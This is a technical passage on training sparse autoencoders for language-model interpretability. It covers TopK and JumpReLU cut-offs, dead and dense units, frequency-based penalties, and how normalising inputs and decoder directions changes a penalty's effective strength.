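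If the two tilted units from the previous section are each 30° away from an input of length 1, activations of 0.577 reconstruct the input perfectly, and an ordinary TopK loss with k = 2 is zero. With only one of the units, still at 0.577, the squared error is 0.33, so the hierarchical loss is about 0.17. A single aligned unit with an activation of 1 brings both losses to zero. The hierarchical loss therefore favors one strong unit over two weaker ones.

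The measured distributions are consistent with this. Training with the loss gave more units a high average squared activation than ordinary training at k = 128, and it shifted firing frequencies towards lower values. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that the loss encourages each unit to be the strongest one when it fires. With 128 of 65,536 units active, the average firing frequency is about 0.2% under either loss, so if most units fire less often, a few others must fire more often.

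Replacing TopK with a constant threshold after training lowered an ordinary TopK SAE's explained variance from 0.858 to 0.851 at an L0 of 64. The explained variance of a hierarchical TopK SAE barely changed.

### Units near the cut-off

A hard cut-off can turn a small change in a pre-activation into a large change in the activation. If a pre-activation falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a JumpReLU unit with a threshold of 0.5 drops from 0.51 to 0, while a ReLU unit with its bias lowered by 0.5 drops only from 0.01 to 0.

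Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often units drop out when a text is reworded. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts and checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. A unit's sensitivity is the probability that it is active on the paraphrase, given that it was active on the original. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small with three sizes, three values of k, and three random seeds for each combination. The table shows the average sensitivity of "rare" units, defined as those with a firing frequency between 0.5% and 5%. The last column gives the share of texts on which the smallest pre-activation kept and the largest one dropped were less than 0.01 apart.

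| k | Sensitivity of rare units | Texts with a near-tie at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

The number of units in the SAE barely affected sensitivity, which was 0.575 with 3,072 units and 0.570 with 12,288. A larger k puts the cut-off further down the ranking, where neighbouring pre-activations are closer together, so a small change can reorder them.

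Active units closer to the cut-off were much more likely to drop out. Huang and colleagues sorted the active units in the SAE with 12,288 units and k = 128 into eight equal groups by their distance from the cut-off. Paraphrasing removed 94% of the closest group, 45% of the fifth group and 0.6% of the furthest. A published JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2 9B showed the same pattern, so it isn't specific to ranking. In that SAE, 62% of the activations closest to their thresholds disappeared, compared with 1.5% of the furthest.

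The evidence that the loss falls selectively on rare units is weaker. Going from 3,072 units with k = 32 to 12,288 units with k = 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare units from 0.650 to 0.585. The sensitivity of medium units, which fire on 5% to 50% of inputs, fell about as much, from 0.683 to 0.617. Units that fire on at least half of all inputs had a smaller drop, from 0.998 to 0.956. The averages also leave out units that fire on fewer than 0.5% of inputs, which are about 74% of the live units in the largest SAE, so the study provides little evidence about the rarest units.

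Two other features of the test make the numbers hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues trained the SAEs on vectors for single tokens but measured sensitivity on the average vector of a whole text. They also acknowledge that some units respond to particular words. Such a unit should switch off when a paraphrase removes its word.

Training the SAE to avoid near-ties at the cut-off halved their share but raised the squared error from 0.88 to 3.58, and the sensitivity of rare units fell to 0.43. A more targeted loss worked better. It compares each unit that was active on the original text with the units just below the cut-off on a paraphrase of it, and penalises the SAE if the originally active unit doesn't rank clearly above them. On texts not used to design the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare units from 0.467 to 0.555, while the squared error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. The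 same loss gained 1.7 percentage points on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and nothing on Gemma-2 9B.

### Learning the activation function

Some newer designs let units have negative activations. AbsTopK keeps the k pre-activations that are furthest from zero, along with their signs. In the first table, AbsTopK with k = 3 would keep 1.9, 1.2 and −1.1, so unit 5 would replace unit 4. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) introduces BiJumpReLU, which has separate learned thresholds for positive and negative values. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly uses a learned "dead zone" around zero, without subtracting the thresholds from activations outside it. In these designs, a unit's histogram can have a gap and a tail on each side of the spike at zero.

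In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) make the shape of the activation function learnable. They replace ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK with a ratio of two polynomials and set any negative output to zero. All units share one function, which adds only 20 parameters. Training starts from an existing SAE and keeps L0 about the same.

When Yin and colleagues started from a ReLU SAE, the activation function developed a steep but smooth jump at the point where units switch on. The result resembles a JumpReLU, although nothing in the design requires a jump. Because the jump is smooth, small activations become scarce but don't disappear from the histogram. Where the function has a slope of 10, for example, it spreads the pre-activations over a range ten times as wide, so the histogram there is a tenth as high.

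The benefit depends on the starting point. The table shows the squared error, multiplied by 100, for SAEs with 4,096 units on the language model Pythia-160M. In the control, Yin and colleagues ran the same extra training with the activation function frozen.

| Starting SAE | L0 | Original error | Control | Learned function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
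| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

Almost all of the improvement over ReLU came from learning the activation function. JumpReLU and TopK already have a hard cut-off, and when training started from them, the learned function kept a sharp jump. On these SAEs, a learned curve seems to improve reconstruction only slightly over a plain jump. Yin and colleagues did not study whether the learned function makes units easier or harder to interpret, beyond checking on eight classification tasks that the units were as useful as those of the original ReLU SAE.

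## Why do some units fire on most inputs and others almost never?

Controlling L0, either with a penalty or by fixing the number of active units, sets the average firing frequency across units but not how widely the frequencies spread around that average. Training can therefore reach the same L0 with very different frequency histograms.

### What L0 leaves open

As noted earlier, the average L0 and the mean firing frequency carry the same information. If unit i has firing frequency f_i and there are M units,

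$$\text{average L0} = f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_M = M \times \text{mean firing frequency}$$

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, point out that an L0 penalty is proportional to the mean of the frequency histogram, so it does not depend on how widely the frequencies are spread around that mean.

| | SAE 1 | SAE 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequencies | 1% for every unit | 50% for 10 units, 0.505% for the other 990 |
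| Average L0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean firing frequency | 1% | 1% |

Two SAEs that average ten firings per token both have an average L0 penalty of 10λ, even if in one of them ten dense units supply five of those firings and the other 990 units share the remaining five. TopK doesn't control this distribution either, because it fixes the total number of firings at k without limiting any one unit's share.

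The penalty adds λ to the loss each time any unit fires, so a unit that lowers the reconstruction error by more than λ on half of all tokens will tend to fire on half of them. Firing rates will inevitably vary because some things a language model represents, such as Arabic script, are rare, while others, such as a token's position in the text, are relevant almost everywhere.

Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of firing frequency in their TopK SAEs roughly follows a bell curve, so a few units fire very often and many fire rarely. Suppose an SAE has 131,072 units and an average L0 of 100, and one standard deviation of the curve is a tenfold change in frequency. The mean frequency is then 0.076%, but half the units fire on less than about 0.005% of tokens. About 70 units fire on more than 10% of tokens and produce roughly 15% of all firings. I assumed this width, and a bell curve is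 least reliable in its tails, but a few dense units don't require a separate mechanism.

### Units that almost never fire

Bricken and colleagues hoped that each unit in their L1 SAEs would end up either meaningful or completely dead, but many were neither. In the two-humped histogram mentioned earlier, units in the right-hand hump fired on roughly one token in 100,000, a hundred times as often as those in the left-hand hump. The researchers judged informally that almost all units in the right-hand hump were interpretable and almost none in the left-hand one were.

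In small experiments, the two humps in firing frequency were often completely separate. With many units and a strong L1 penalty, they often overlapped, and frequency alone was not enough to separate the groups. Combining frequency with each unit's bias and the alignment between its encoder and decoder directions did separate them.

In Neel Nanda's replication of the paper, one input activated 95% of an SAE's rare units. About 60% of the SAE's units were rare, which Nanda defined as firing on fewer than one token in 10,000. The rare units fired together because their encoder directions were almost identical, though their decoder directions were unrelated. When Nanda trained a second SAE from a different random seed, its rare units had the same encoder direction, which made that direction look like a real property of the language model.

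In February 2024, Anthropic offered a less exciting explanation for units that almost never fire. Suppose a unit starts with a decoder direction that doesn't help reconstruction. Whenever it fires with activation a, it raises the squared error by about a² and the penalty by λa. Both terms push the activation down, so training lowers the unit's bias and removes its encoder weights on the neurons that activated it.

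The remaining weights are on a few language model neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. After the encoder subtracts the decoder's bias, these neurons have a nearly constant nonzero value. A weight of the opposite sign then lowers the pre-activation on every input, just as a negative bias would. All the useless units are pushed the same way, so their encoder directions end up the same, while their decoder directions stay close to random because the units never learned anything. On this account, the left-hand hump consists of units that the L1 penalty is turning off before they learn a useful direction.

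The account predicts that rare units should become rarer with more training. Bricken and colleagues found that more of them stopped firing altogether in longer runs. Nanda's run fits less well, because its rare units fired more often late in training, going from fewer than one token in 100,000 to between one in 30,000 and one in 10,000.

Gao and colleagues saw no second hump in the distribution of firing rates for their TopK SAEs. They trained those SAEs without an L1 penalty, which can kill units, and with a special loss that revives dead ones, so it's hard to say which of these choices removed the hump.

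### Why a silent unit stays silent

For a ReLU unit with encoder weights w, decoder direction d, pre-activation z and activation h, the gradients of the reconstruction error on one input are

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial h}\;\text{ReLU}'(z)\;(x-b'), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial d} = 2h\,(\hat{x}-x)$$

If z is negative, both h and the slope ReLU′(z) are zero, so the unit's encoder weights, decoder weights and bias get no gradient from that input. Training therefore doesn't push the unit to fire there, even if firing would have helped a great deal. A unit with a negative pre-activation on every input stays inactive unless something else changes its pre-activations, such as a shift in the decoder's bias b′.

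A TopK unit outside the top k also gets no gradient, though it can become active again if the pre-activations of competing units decrease. A JumpReLU unit's threshold gets a gradient only from inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around it, so an inactive unit can recover only if its pre-activations come close to the threshold.

Neither an L1 nor an L0 penalty prevents dead units, since both are lowest for a unit that never fires. The classic KL penalty does penalise such units, because its target for each unit is above zero. By the formula derived earlier, a sigmoid unit stuck near 0 with a target of 0.1 still gets an upward push of about 0.1 × β on its bias. But a target for each unit only works if the activation function lets some gradient through. The same penalty would do nothing for a dead ReLU unit, because the slope there is exactly zero.

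### Bringing dead units back

Bricken and colleagues restarted dead units with a procedure they call resampling. At four points in training, they looked for units that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million tokens. They then measured the loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead unit, with probability proportional to the square of the input's loss.

They then rescaled this input to length 1 and made it the unit's new decoder direction. The new encoder weights pointed the same way but were a fifth as long as the average for live units, and the bias was zero, so the unit would at first fire weakly on similar inputs and disturb the other units as little as possible. Even so, the loss jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge.

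The way rare units are restarted may affect how many units end up rare. Nanda simply gave rare units new random weights and ended up with 60% of all units in the rare group. For the 4,096-unit SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, Nanda reports 7% rare and 4% dead, and suggests the different restart method as a possible cause.

Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of units dead when they took no precautions. They made two changes. The first was to start each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that a unit initially responds to the same pattern that it adds to the reconstruction. The second was an auxiliary loss, which works in four steps:

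1. Mark a unit as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute what the SAE missed on an input, e = x − x̂.
3. Reconstruct e using only the dead units with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them.
4. Add the squared error of this second reconstruction to the loss, multiplied by about 1/32.

Dead units get a gradient even when they are outside the top k, and it trains them to reconstruct whatever the live units miss. This adds about 10% to the computation. With both changes, only 7% of the units in the 16-million-unit SAE were dead.

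JumpReLU SAEs may need less intervention to prevent dead units. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained them without resampling or an auxiliary loss and found few dead units, which they defined as units that fire on fewer than one token in 10 million. However, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) still uses an auxiliary loss to revive dead units in both its JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs.

Some dead units are close copies of live ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for units with nearly identical decoder directions in SAEs published by Google DeepMind. In one SAE with about 262,000 units, the paper checked the nearest neighbours of some of these units and found that none of the neighbours fired across more than 250 million tokens. The paper treats these copies as an artefact of training. The L0 penalty plausibly explains why one of them dies,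 because two copies that fire together add 2λ to the loss, while one copy could do the same job and add only λ.

### Units that fire on more than 10% of tokens

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with about 131,000 units on Google's Gemma 2 9B, measuring how often each unit fired on 10,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs consistently had more units that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and JumpReLU had no more of them than TopK. The sparsest SAEs had almost no such units.

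The ranking depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1% of tokens instead of 10%, Gated SAEs had about as many frequent units as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at high L0. So Gated SAEs lack extremely frequent units, but they don't have fewer frequent units overall.

Even in the least sparse SAEs, fewer than 0.06% of units, or at most 78, fired on over 10% of tokens. But 78 such units would supply about eight or more of the active units on an average token. All the SAEs had an L0 below 100, so a tiny share of the units can make up a sizeable share of those active on a token.

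Dense units become much more common when L0 is very high. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme solution in which the SAE learns the k directions that explain the most variance and uses them on every input. Their SAEs for GPT-2 small, which take input vectors with 768 entries, began to have many dense units at about k = 256, and especially at k = 512.

In one set of GPT-2 SAEs with ordinary values of k, the densest units were much the same from one SAE to the next. One unit fired on about 40% of tokens, increasingly towards the end of a text, and another fired on about 35%, more towards the beginning. A unit for repetitive sequences, such as lists of dates or chess moves, fired on about 20%.

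Some dense units also had an opposite, a unit whose decoder direction pointed almost exactly the other way. We would expect this for a signal that can be positive or negative, because a ReLU-like unit can add its direction but not subtract it. Suppose the input's strength along some direction follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two opposite JumpReLU units with λ = 0.25 each settle at a threshold of 0.5, by the rule derived in the previous section. Each fires on 31% of inputs, and together they leave only 3% of the variance along that direction unexplained. Gao and colleagues explain the pairs differently. The less dense unit of each pair always seemed uninterpretable to them, so they suspect an optimisation failure in which one unit cancels out the other's spurious activations.

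An L1 penalty might discourage dense units, as Anthropic had suspected in its work on the tanh penalty. In a discussion of the paper *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers guessed that replacing L0 with L1 would remove the dense units, but the team had not checked. The switch to L1 did give a worse tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction error.

### Making frequent firing more expensive

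Smith and colleagues changed the penalty so that it depends on the spread of the histogram as well as its mean. They added a term that is quadratic in each unit's firing frequency, which gives a penalty of the form

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

The first part is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second part is negligible for units that fire much less often than the frequency scale f₀, equal to the first part at f₀, and larger above it. Here are the two SAEs from the start of the section again, with λ left out and f₀ = 0.1. The last row is just the sum of the squared frequencies, without the L0 part.

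| | All units at 1% | 10 units at 50%, 990 at 0.505% |
|---|---|---|
| L0 penalty | 10 | 10 |
| Quadratic-frequency penalty | 11 | 35 |
| Squared frequencies alone | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The ten dense units account for 30 of the 35. The penalty affects training through its slope, which is how much one more firing adds to the penalty.

| Firing frequency | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
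| Quadratic-frequency penalty | 1.002 | 1.2 | 3 | 11 |
| Squared frequencies alone, divided by f₀ | 0.002 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |

The last row shows why Smith and colleagues kept the L0 term. A penalty on squared frequencies alone has no extra hyperparameter to tune, but it barely penalizes rare units for firing, so they tend to fire more often. At a fixed L0, this penalty is lowest when all units have the same frequency, so it moves units away from both ends of the histogram. The combined penalty treats rare units almost exactly as L0 does and mainly affects the right-hand tail.

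In a JumpReLU SAE, the extra slope raises a dense unit's threshold. For the pair of opposite units above, with f₀ = 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 1.0, and each unit's frequency falls from 31% to about 16%. The share of the variance they leave unexplained rises from 3% to 21%. The penalty roughly halves how often the units fire by cutting off their weaker activations, but it doesn't change what they represent.

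Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on SAEs with about 131,000 units, trained from scratch on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They tried two values of f₀, chosen to suppress units that fire on more than about 10% of tokens, and compared the results with ordinary JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

The penalty removed most of the dense units and hardly changed the rest of the frequency histogram. At the same L0, the reconstruction error was slightly higher than for ordinary JumpReLU, but it still compared favourably with TopK and Gated. This partly addresses a concern from the original JumpReLU paper, where Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested that Gated SAEs might already be close to the best possible for SAEs without dense units. If so, removing the dense units would eliminate JumpReLU's advantage.

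### Scoring units by how often they fire

Smith and colleagues used an automated score to test whether the remaining units were easier to understand. A language model reads texts on which a unit does and does not fire, and writes an explanation of the unit. It then uses the explanation to estimate how strongly the unit responds to new texts. The score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the real activations.

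Researchers usually average this score over units, but Smith and colleagues argue that the plain average can mislead. In their extreme example, an SAE has a vast number of units that each respond to one specific pair of tokens, plus just enough dense units to reconstruct the whole input by themselves. Its average score would be excellent, even though the dense units, which nobody can interpret, do all the reconstruction.

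They recommend also weighting each unit's score by its firing frequency. Suppose the 990 rare units in the second SAE above each score 0.8 and the ten dense ones each score 0.1. The plain average is 0.79, but the weighted average is 0.45 because half of all firings come from the dense units. The weighted average is the expected score for a randomly chosen firing, so it is closer to what a researcher sees when reading through the active units on a piece of text.

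The unweighted average interpretability scores showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs were slightly ahead. The weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly all the SAEs. SAEs with the new penalty tended to score better than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, and their scores rose again above a certain L0, which Smith and colleagues could not explain. Gated SAEs seemed to score best at low L0. In every comparison by frequency, units that fired more often were harder to interpret on average, though some units that fired often were still interpretable.

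### Are dense units a fault in the SAE or a fact about the model?

Smith and colleagues did not claim that their penalty was an overall improvement. They had not tested it on practical tasks and were unsure whether dense units should be removed at all. They also suspected that the penalty might just split each dense unit into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret.

The formula rewards this kind of splitting. With f₀ = 0.1, one unit that fires on 50% of tokens adds 3 to the penalty (before multiplying by λ). Ten units that each take over a tenth of its firings add 0.75 in total. The L0 part is 0.5 in both cases, and the reconstruction can be the same. The frequency histogram would look much better, but a researcher would have ten puzzling units instead of one.

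A reader of the post objected that the spread of the histogram has no principled significance, whereas the usual sparsity loss is at least related to how short a description of the input vectors can be. A team member replied that ad hoc training methods have often worked well in machine learning, as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader doubted that the automated scores measure this. The team did not pursue the question, since it had announced in the same post that it was putting basic SAE research aside for now.

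Sun and colleagues took the opposite view of dense units in a paper published later that year. Rajamanoharan worked on both that paper and the penalty. In their main experiment, they tested whether dense units come from the training method or from the language model. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense units span, meaning all the vectors that combinations of their directions can produce. They then removed this subspace from the input vectors and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of units that weren't dense.

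The new SAE had far fewer dense units than the original, while the control still had many. This held with both 16,384 and 32,768 units. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense units, which levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

The experiment is good evidence that dense units depend on something specific in the language model's vectors, but weaker evidence that each dense unit means something. The control removed the same number of directions, but not necessarily the same amount of variance, so an SAE that used dense units only to cover high-variance directions could have produced the same result. Layer 25 is also the model's last layer, and Sun and colleagues found that dense units become more common in the last two layers.

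They also found that most dense units come in opposite pairs, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. This held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs and for both GPT-2 and Gemma. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two units of a pair never fire together. It also reports that the dense units span the same subspace in SAEs trained from different random seeds, but that the individual units differ.

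That last finding suggests that both sides may be partly right. The subspace is a property of the language model, but the units may be an arbitrary set of axes for it. Sparsity normally helps to identify the right axes, because they need fewer active units. If every direction in the subspace is active on most tokens, however, sparsity barely distinguishes one set of axes from another. Sun and colleagues accept that dense units may span the true directions without lining up with them.

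For the rest of their case, they examined published JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 units for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and described six classes of dense units, based on what the units do.

| Class | What the units respond to or do | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Sentences and paragraphs in early layers, whole texts throughout |
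| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Early layers |
| Context-binding | Whatever the current passage is about | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Last layers |
| Alphabet | Raise or lower the probability of tokens with a given first letter | Last layer |
| Principal component | The direction with the most variance | Throughout |

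The strongest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues' interventions in the model. When they removed the direction of one pair of nullspace units, the entropy of the model's predictions fell, so the model became more certain about the next token. The effect was much smaller when they froze the scaling factor that the model applies before its output. The model therefore seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence.

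Context-binding units respond to different things in different texts. In one text, a pair of opposite units separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from press conferences. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along each unit's direction while it continued a text, then used another language model to judge which unit's examples the continuation resembled. For the most responsive pairs, the result was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Such a unit would score poorly on an automated explanation that looks for one fixed meaning, even if it has a clear role, so a low score doesn't prove that a dense unit is noise.

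In the last layer, 20% of the dense units were alphabet units and 40% were aligned with the nullspace, though some units met the tests for more than one class. But across the whole model, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense units. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of several sparse features, which is closer to what the quadratic-frequency penalty assumes. Such a mixture and a unit that tracks position may both fire on 30% of tokens, and a penalty based only on frequency would then be the same for both.

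*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still relied mainly on JumpReLU and an ordinary L0 penalty to train its SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. With this penalty, the reconstruction error determines how firing frequencies vary across units.

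## How does normalisation change the effect of a penalty?

We can't interpret a penalty weight without knowing the scale of everything else in the loss. The same weight on the same data can give a sparse code or a dense one, depending on the scale of the input vectors.

### The scale of the inputs

Suppose we multiply every input by c. A ReLU autoencoder can copy the new inputs just as well as the old ones if it keeps its decoder directions and multiplies its biases and activations by c. The squared error then grows by c², but L1 grows only by c:

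$$c^2\,\text{error} + \lambda\, c\,\text{L1} = c^2\left(\text{error} + \frac{\lambda}{c}\,\text{L1}\right)$$

The factor c² multiplies the whole loss, so it doesn't affect which code is best. Dropping it leaves the original loss with a penalty weight of λ/c instead of λ. The table shows this for c = 10, using the three true values from the soft-thresholding example.

| | True values | Activations | Activations in the original units |
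|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs, λ = 0.4 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0 |
| Inputs × 10, λ = 0.4 | 10, 3, 1 | 9.8, 2.8, 0.8 | 0.98, 0.28, 0.08 |
| Inputs × 10, λ = 4 | 10, 3, 1 | 8, 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0 |

With the old λ, the penalty is ten times weaker, so the third unit stays on and there is much less shrinkage. Raising λ to 4 restores the original code.

Multiplying the inputs by c affects other penalties differently. An L0 penalty stays the same while the squared error grows by c², so its weight acts like λ/c², a hundredth of the original for c = 10. A squared L2 penalty grows as fast as the error, so its effective weight doesn't change. TopK has no penalty, and multiplying all pre-activations by 10 doesn't change their ranking, so it selects the same latents.

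The same calculation applies to single inputs. If one token's vector is ten times as long as another's, the L1 penalty is effectively ten times weaker for that token, so more units stay active.

This causes trouble when researchers use one penalty weight for every layer of a language model. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 forum post, shows that the lengths of GPT-2 small's internal vectors differ between layers in both mean and spread. The post also reports that SAEs trained on all the layers at once with a shared λ varied enormously in sparsity from layer to layer. At least some of that variation must have come from the scale of the vectors.

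### One constant for the whole dataset

The simplest remedy is to multiply the whole dataset by one number. In April 2024, Anthropic chose the number so that the average length of a vector was √n, where n is its number of entries. Anthropic wanted λ to mean the same thing for models of different sizes. For their JumpReLU SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled theirs to an average squared length of 1.

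Equivalent penalty weights differ greatly between the two conventions. A vector with 1,024 entries is about 32 times as long under Anthropic's convention as under the other, so an L1 weight of 5 under Anthropic's corresponds to roughly 0.16 (5/32) under the other.

The conventions also rest on different assumptions about larger models. If an input is the sum of k perpendicular directions, each with strength s, its squared length is ks². As models grow, s stays the same under Anthropic's convention only if k grows in proportion to the input dimension n, and under the fixed-length convention only if k stays constant. I don't know of a reason to be sure of either assumption.

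Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, with their scaling, their default settings transferred quite reliably to other models and layers. The scaling matters for λ and also for the narrow window that JumpReLU training uses to estimate the gradient of a threshold. If the inputs had ten times the norm, pre-activations would spread over ten times the range, and a window of the same width would contain about a tenth as many of them.

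But equal lengths don't guarantee equal sparsity. Anthropic published results for three sets of inputs, all scaled the same way, with 131,072 units and λ = 5.

| Inputs | L0 | L1 | L1 / L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of a one-layer model | 38.7 | 11.6 | 0.30 |
| Neurons in a four-layer model | 69.9 | 56.9 | 0.81 |
| Residual stream of the four-layer model | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.58 |

L0 still varies by a factor of two and L1 by a factor of five. The constant fixes only the average length of these inputs, which presumably also differ in how well a few directions can describe them.

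### Centring, z-scoring and whitening

Centring subtracts the average input vector from every input. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this before training with an L1 penalty, so that units learn how inputs differ from the average rather than learning the average itself. Many SAEs have a learned decoder bias that can serve the same purpose.

The effective strength of an L1 penalty depends on whether activations are centred before they are scaled. Suppose the average vector has length 3 and the variation around it has an average squared length of 1, so the activations have an average squared length of 10. Scaling that to 1 shrinks the variation by √10, which makes the penalty 3.2 times stronger on the variation than if we had centred first. A dominant direction has the same effect. Delisle and Tan found one that holds 97% of the variance in the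 middle of GPT-2. Scaling the total variance to 1 then leaves only 0.03 for everything else, so the penalty is almost six times stronger on the rest than if the rest had a variance of 1.

Z-scoring subtracts the mean of each entry of the input vector and divides by that entry's standard deviation. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) applied it in *PHYSSAE* to SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations.

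Z-scoring the input makes L1 treat all its entries alike. Suppose two entries have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and one hidden unit points along each. With λ = 1, the penalty subtracts 0.5 from each unit's activation, which is 5% of a typical activation for the first and 50% for the second. After z-scoring, it is 50% for both.

The second reason is that fixing the decoder directions at length one is only meaningful for standardised inputs. This seems weaker to me, because the constraint removes an ambiguity of scale whatever the inputs look like.

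Z-scoring also sets the overall scale of the inputs, since a vector with n standardised entries has an average squared length of n. Patil and colleagues used a λ of 0.02, which subtracts only 0.01 from activations, while the input entries vary by about 1. On average, 77 to 141 of their 512 units were active on an input, which is very dense by the standards of language-model SAEs.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) also z-scores its inputs, but for TopK SAEs, which have no penalty weight for the scaling to distort. The scaling still affects which errors count most, and so which directions the units learn.

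Whitening also removes the correlations between entries. It rotates the inputs onto uncorrelated directions and divides the values along each one by their standard deviation. Ng used whitened photographs to train the autoencoder whose units detected edges, and *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) recommends whitening for SAEs.

Whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation, which mostly amplifies noise in directions that hardly vary. Delisle and Tan therefore add a small constant to every variance before dividing, equal to 0.0001 times the largest variance. A direction whose original variance equals this constant ends up with half the variance of a strong one. Even so, whitening makes a direction with 0.1% of the variance count about as much in the error as one with 50%, whether or not it affects the language model's output.

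Scaling activations by a single constant leaves the fraction of variance unexplained unchanged, but z-scoring and whitening change it. Delisle and Tan therefore undo all preprocessing before they measure reconstruction error.

### Scaling each input separately

Dividing each vector by its own length makes an L1 penalty equally strong on every input. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of robot-control models, does this after subtracting a learned bias and the mean of the vector's own entries. The SAE then doesn't have to encode the length, but the length must be stored separately to rebuild the original vector. Delisle and Tan count such stored numbers along with L0 when comparing methods, which seems fair.

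*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changes the encoder instead. An ordinary unit's pre-activation grows in proportion to the length of the input, even though, the paper argues, two vectors with the same direction look almost identical to the language model. It replaces the pre-activation with

$$\|x\|^a \cos(x, w)$$

where w is the unit's encoder direction. With a = 1 this is the ordinary score (for an encoder direction of length one), and with a = 0 only the direction matters. On unusually long vectors from the language model Qwen3-8B, a standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs. With the new score they were 0.55 times as long, which is much closer but still only about half the right length.

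### The length of the decoder directions

As noted earlier, a unit's activation h can halve while its decoder direction d doubles, without changing the reconstruction:

$$h\,d = \frac{h}{2}\,(2d)$$

Halving every hidden activation and doubling the decoder weights leaves the reconstruction and the set of active units unchanged, but halves the L1 penalty. Doing this ten times divides the penalty by 1,024. Without a further constraint, training can therefore push the penalty arbitrarily close to zero while every unit stays active.

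The older rule keeps every decoder direction at length one, which Patil and colleagues enforce by dividing each direction by its length after every training step. The newer rule, from Anthropic, puts the lengths into the penalty instead:

$$\lambda \sum_i h_i\,\|d_i\|$$

If the penalty uses h‖d‖, the activation times the length of its decoder direction, halving h and doubling d changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. Any SAE trained this way can be converted to an equivalent one with directions of length one by multiplying each unit's encoder weights and bias by ‖d‖ and dividing d by ‖d‖. Anthropic makes this conversion after training to simplify its analysis code.

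So the two rules allow the same set of codes with the same penalties, and any difference between them must come from how training reaches those codes. Anthropic believed the change was the most important one it had made to its training since 2023. With all the new training changes combined, fewer than 1% of units were dead, even without resampling, but Anthropic had not tested every change separately.

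Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs trained with the original L1 penalty needed resampling, and even then about 40% of their units were dead at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. With the length-weighted penalty, they needed no resampling and reached a similar trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. This version also let the second reconstruction error train the decoder, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

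In principle, an L0 penalty needs no normalisation rule. Dividing a JumpReLU unit's activation and threshold by the same positive number does not change L0, so rescaling cannot lower the penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the decoder vectors at unit length in their main experiments, then found that dropping the constraint gave the same trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

In January 2025, Anthropic described a recipe combining JumpReLU units with a tanh penalty, λ tanh(4h‖d‖) for each unit. With this penalty, the scale of the inputs affects the penalty's shape as well as its strength. Activations of 0.05 and 0.5 (with directions of length one) give 0.20 and 0.96 before multiplying by λ. On inputs ten times as long, the same two units would give 0.96 and 1.00, so the penalty would come close to counting them. The recipe keeps Anthropic's earlier scaling of the dataset.

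### Why a target of 0.1 needs a bounded unit

For a sigmoid unit, a target activation of 0.1 means a tenth of the maximum. A ReLU unit has no maximum, so the target has no such meaning, and the KL penalty fails even when the unit's average activation stays below 1, where the formula can still be computed.

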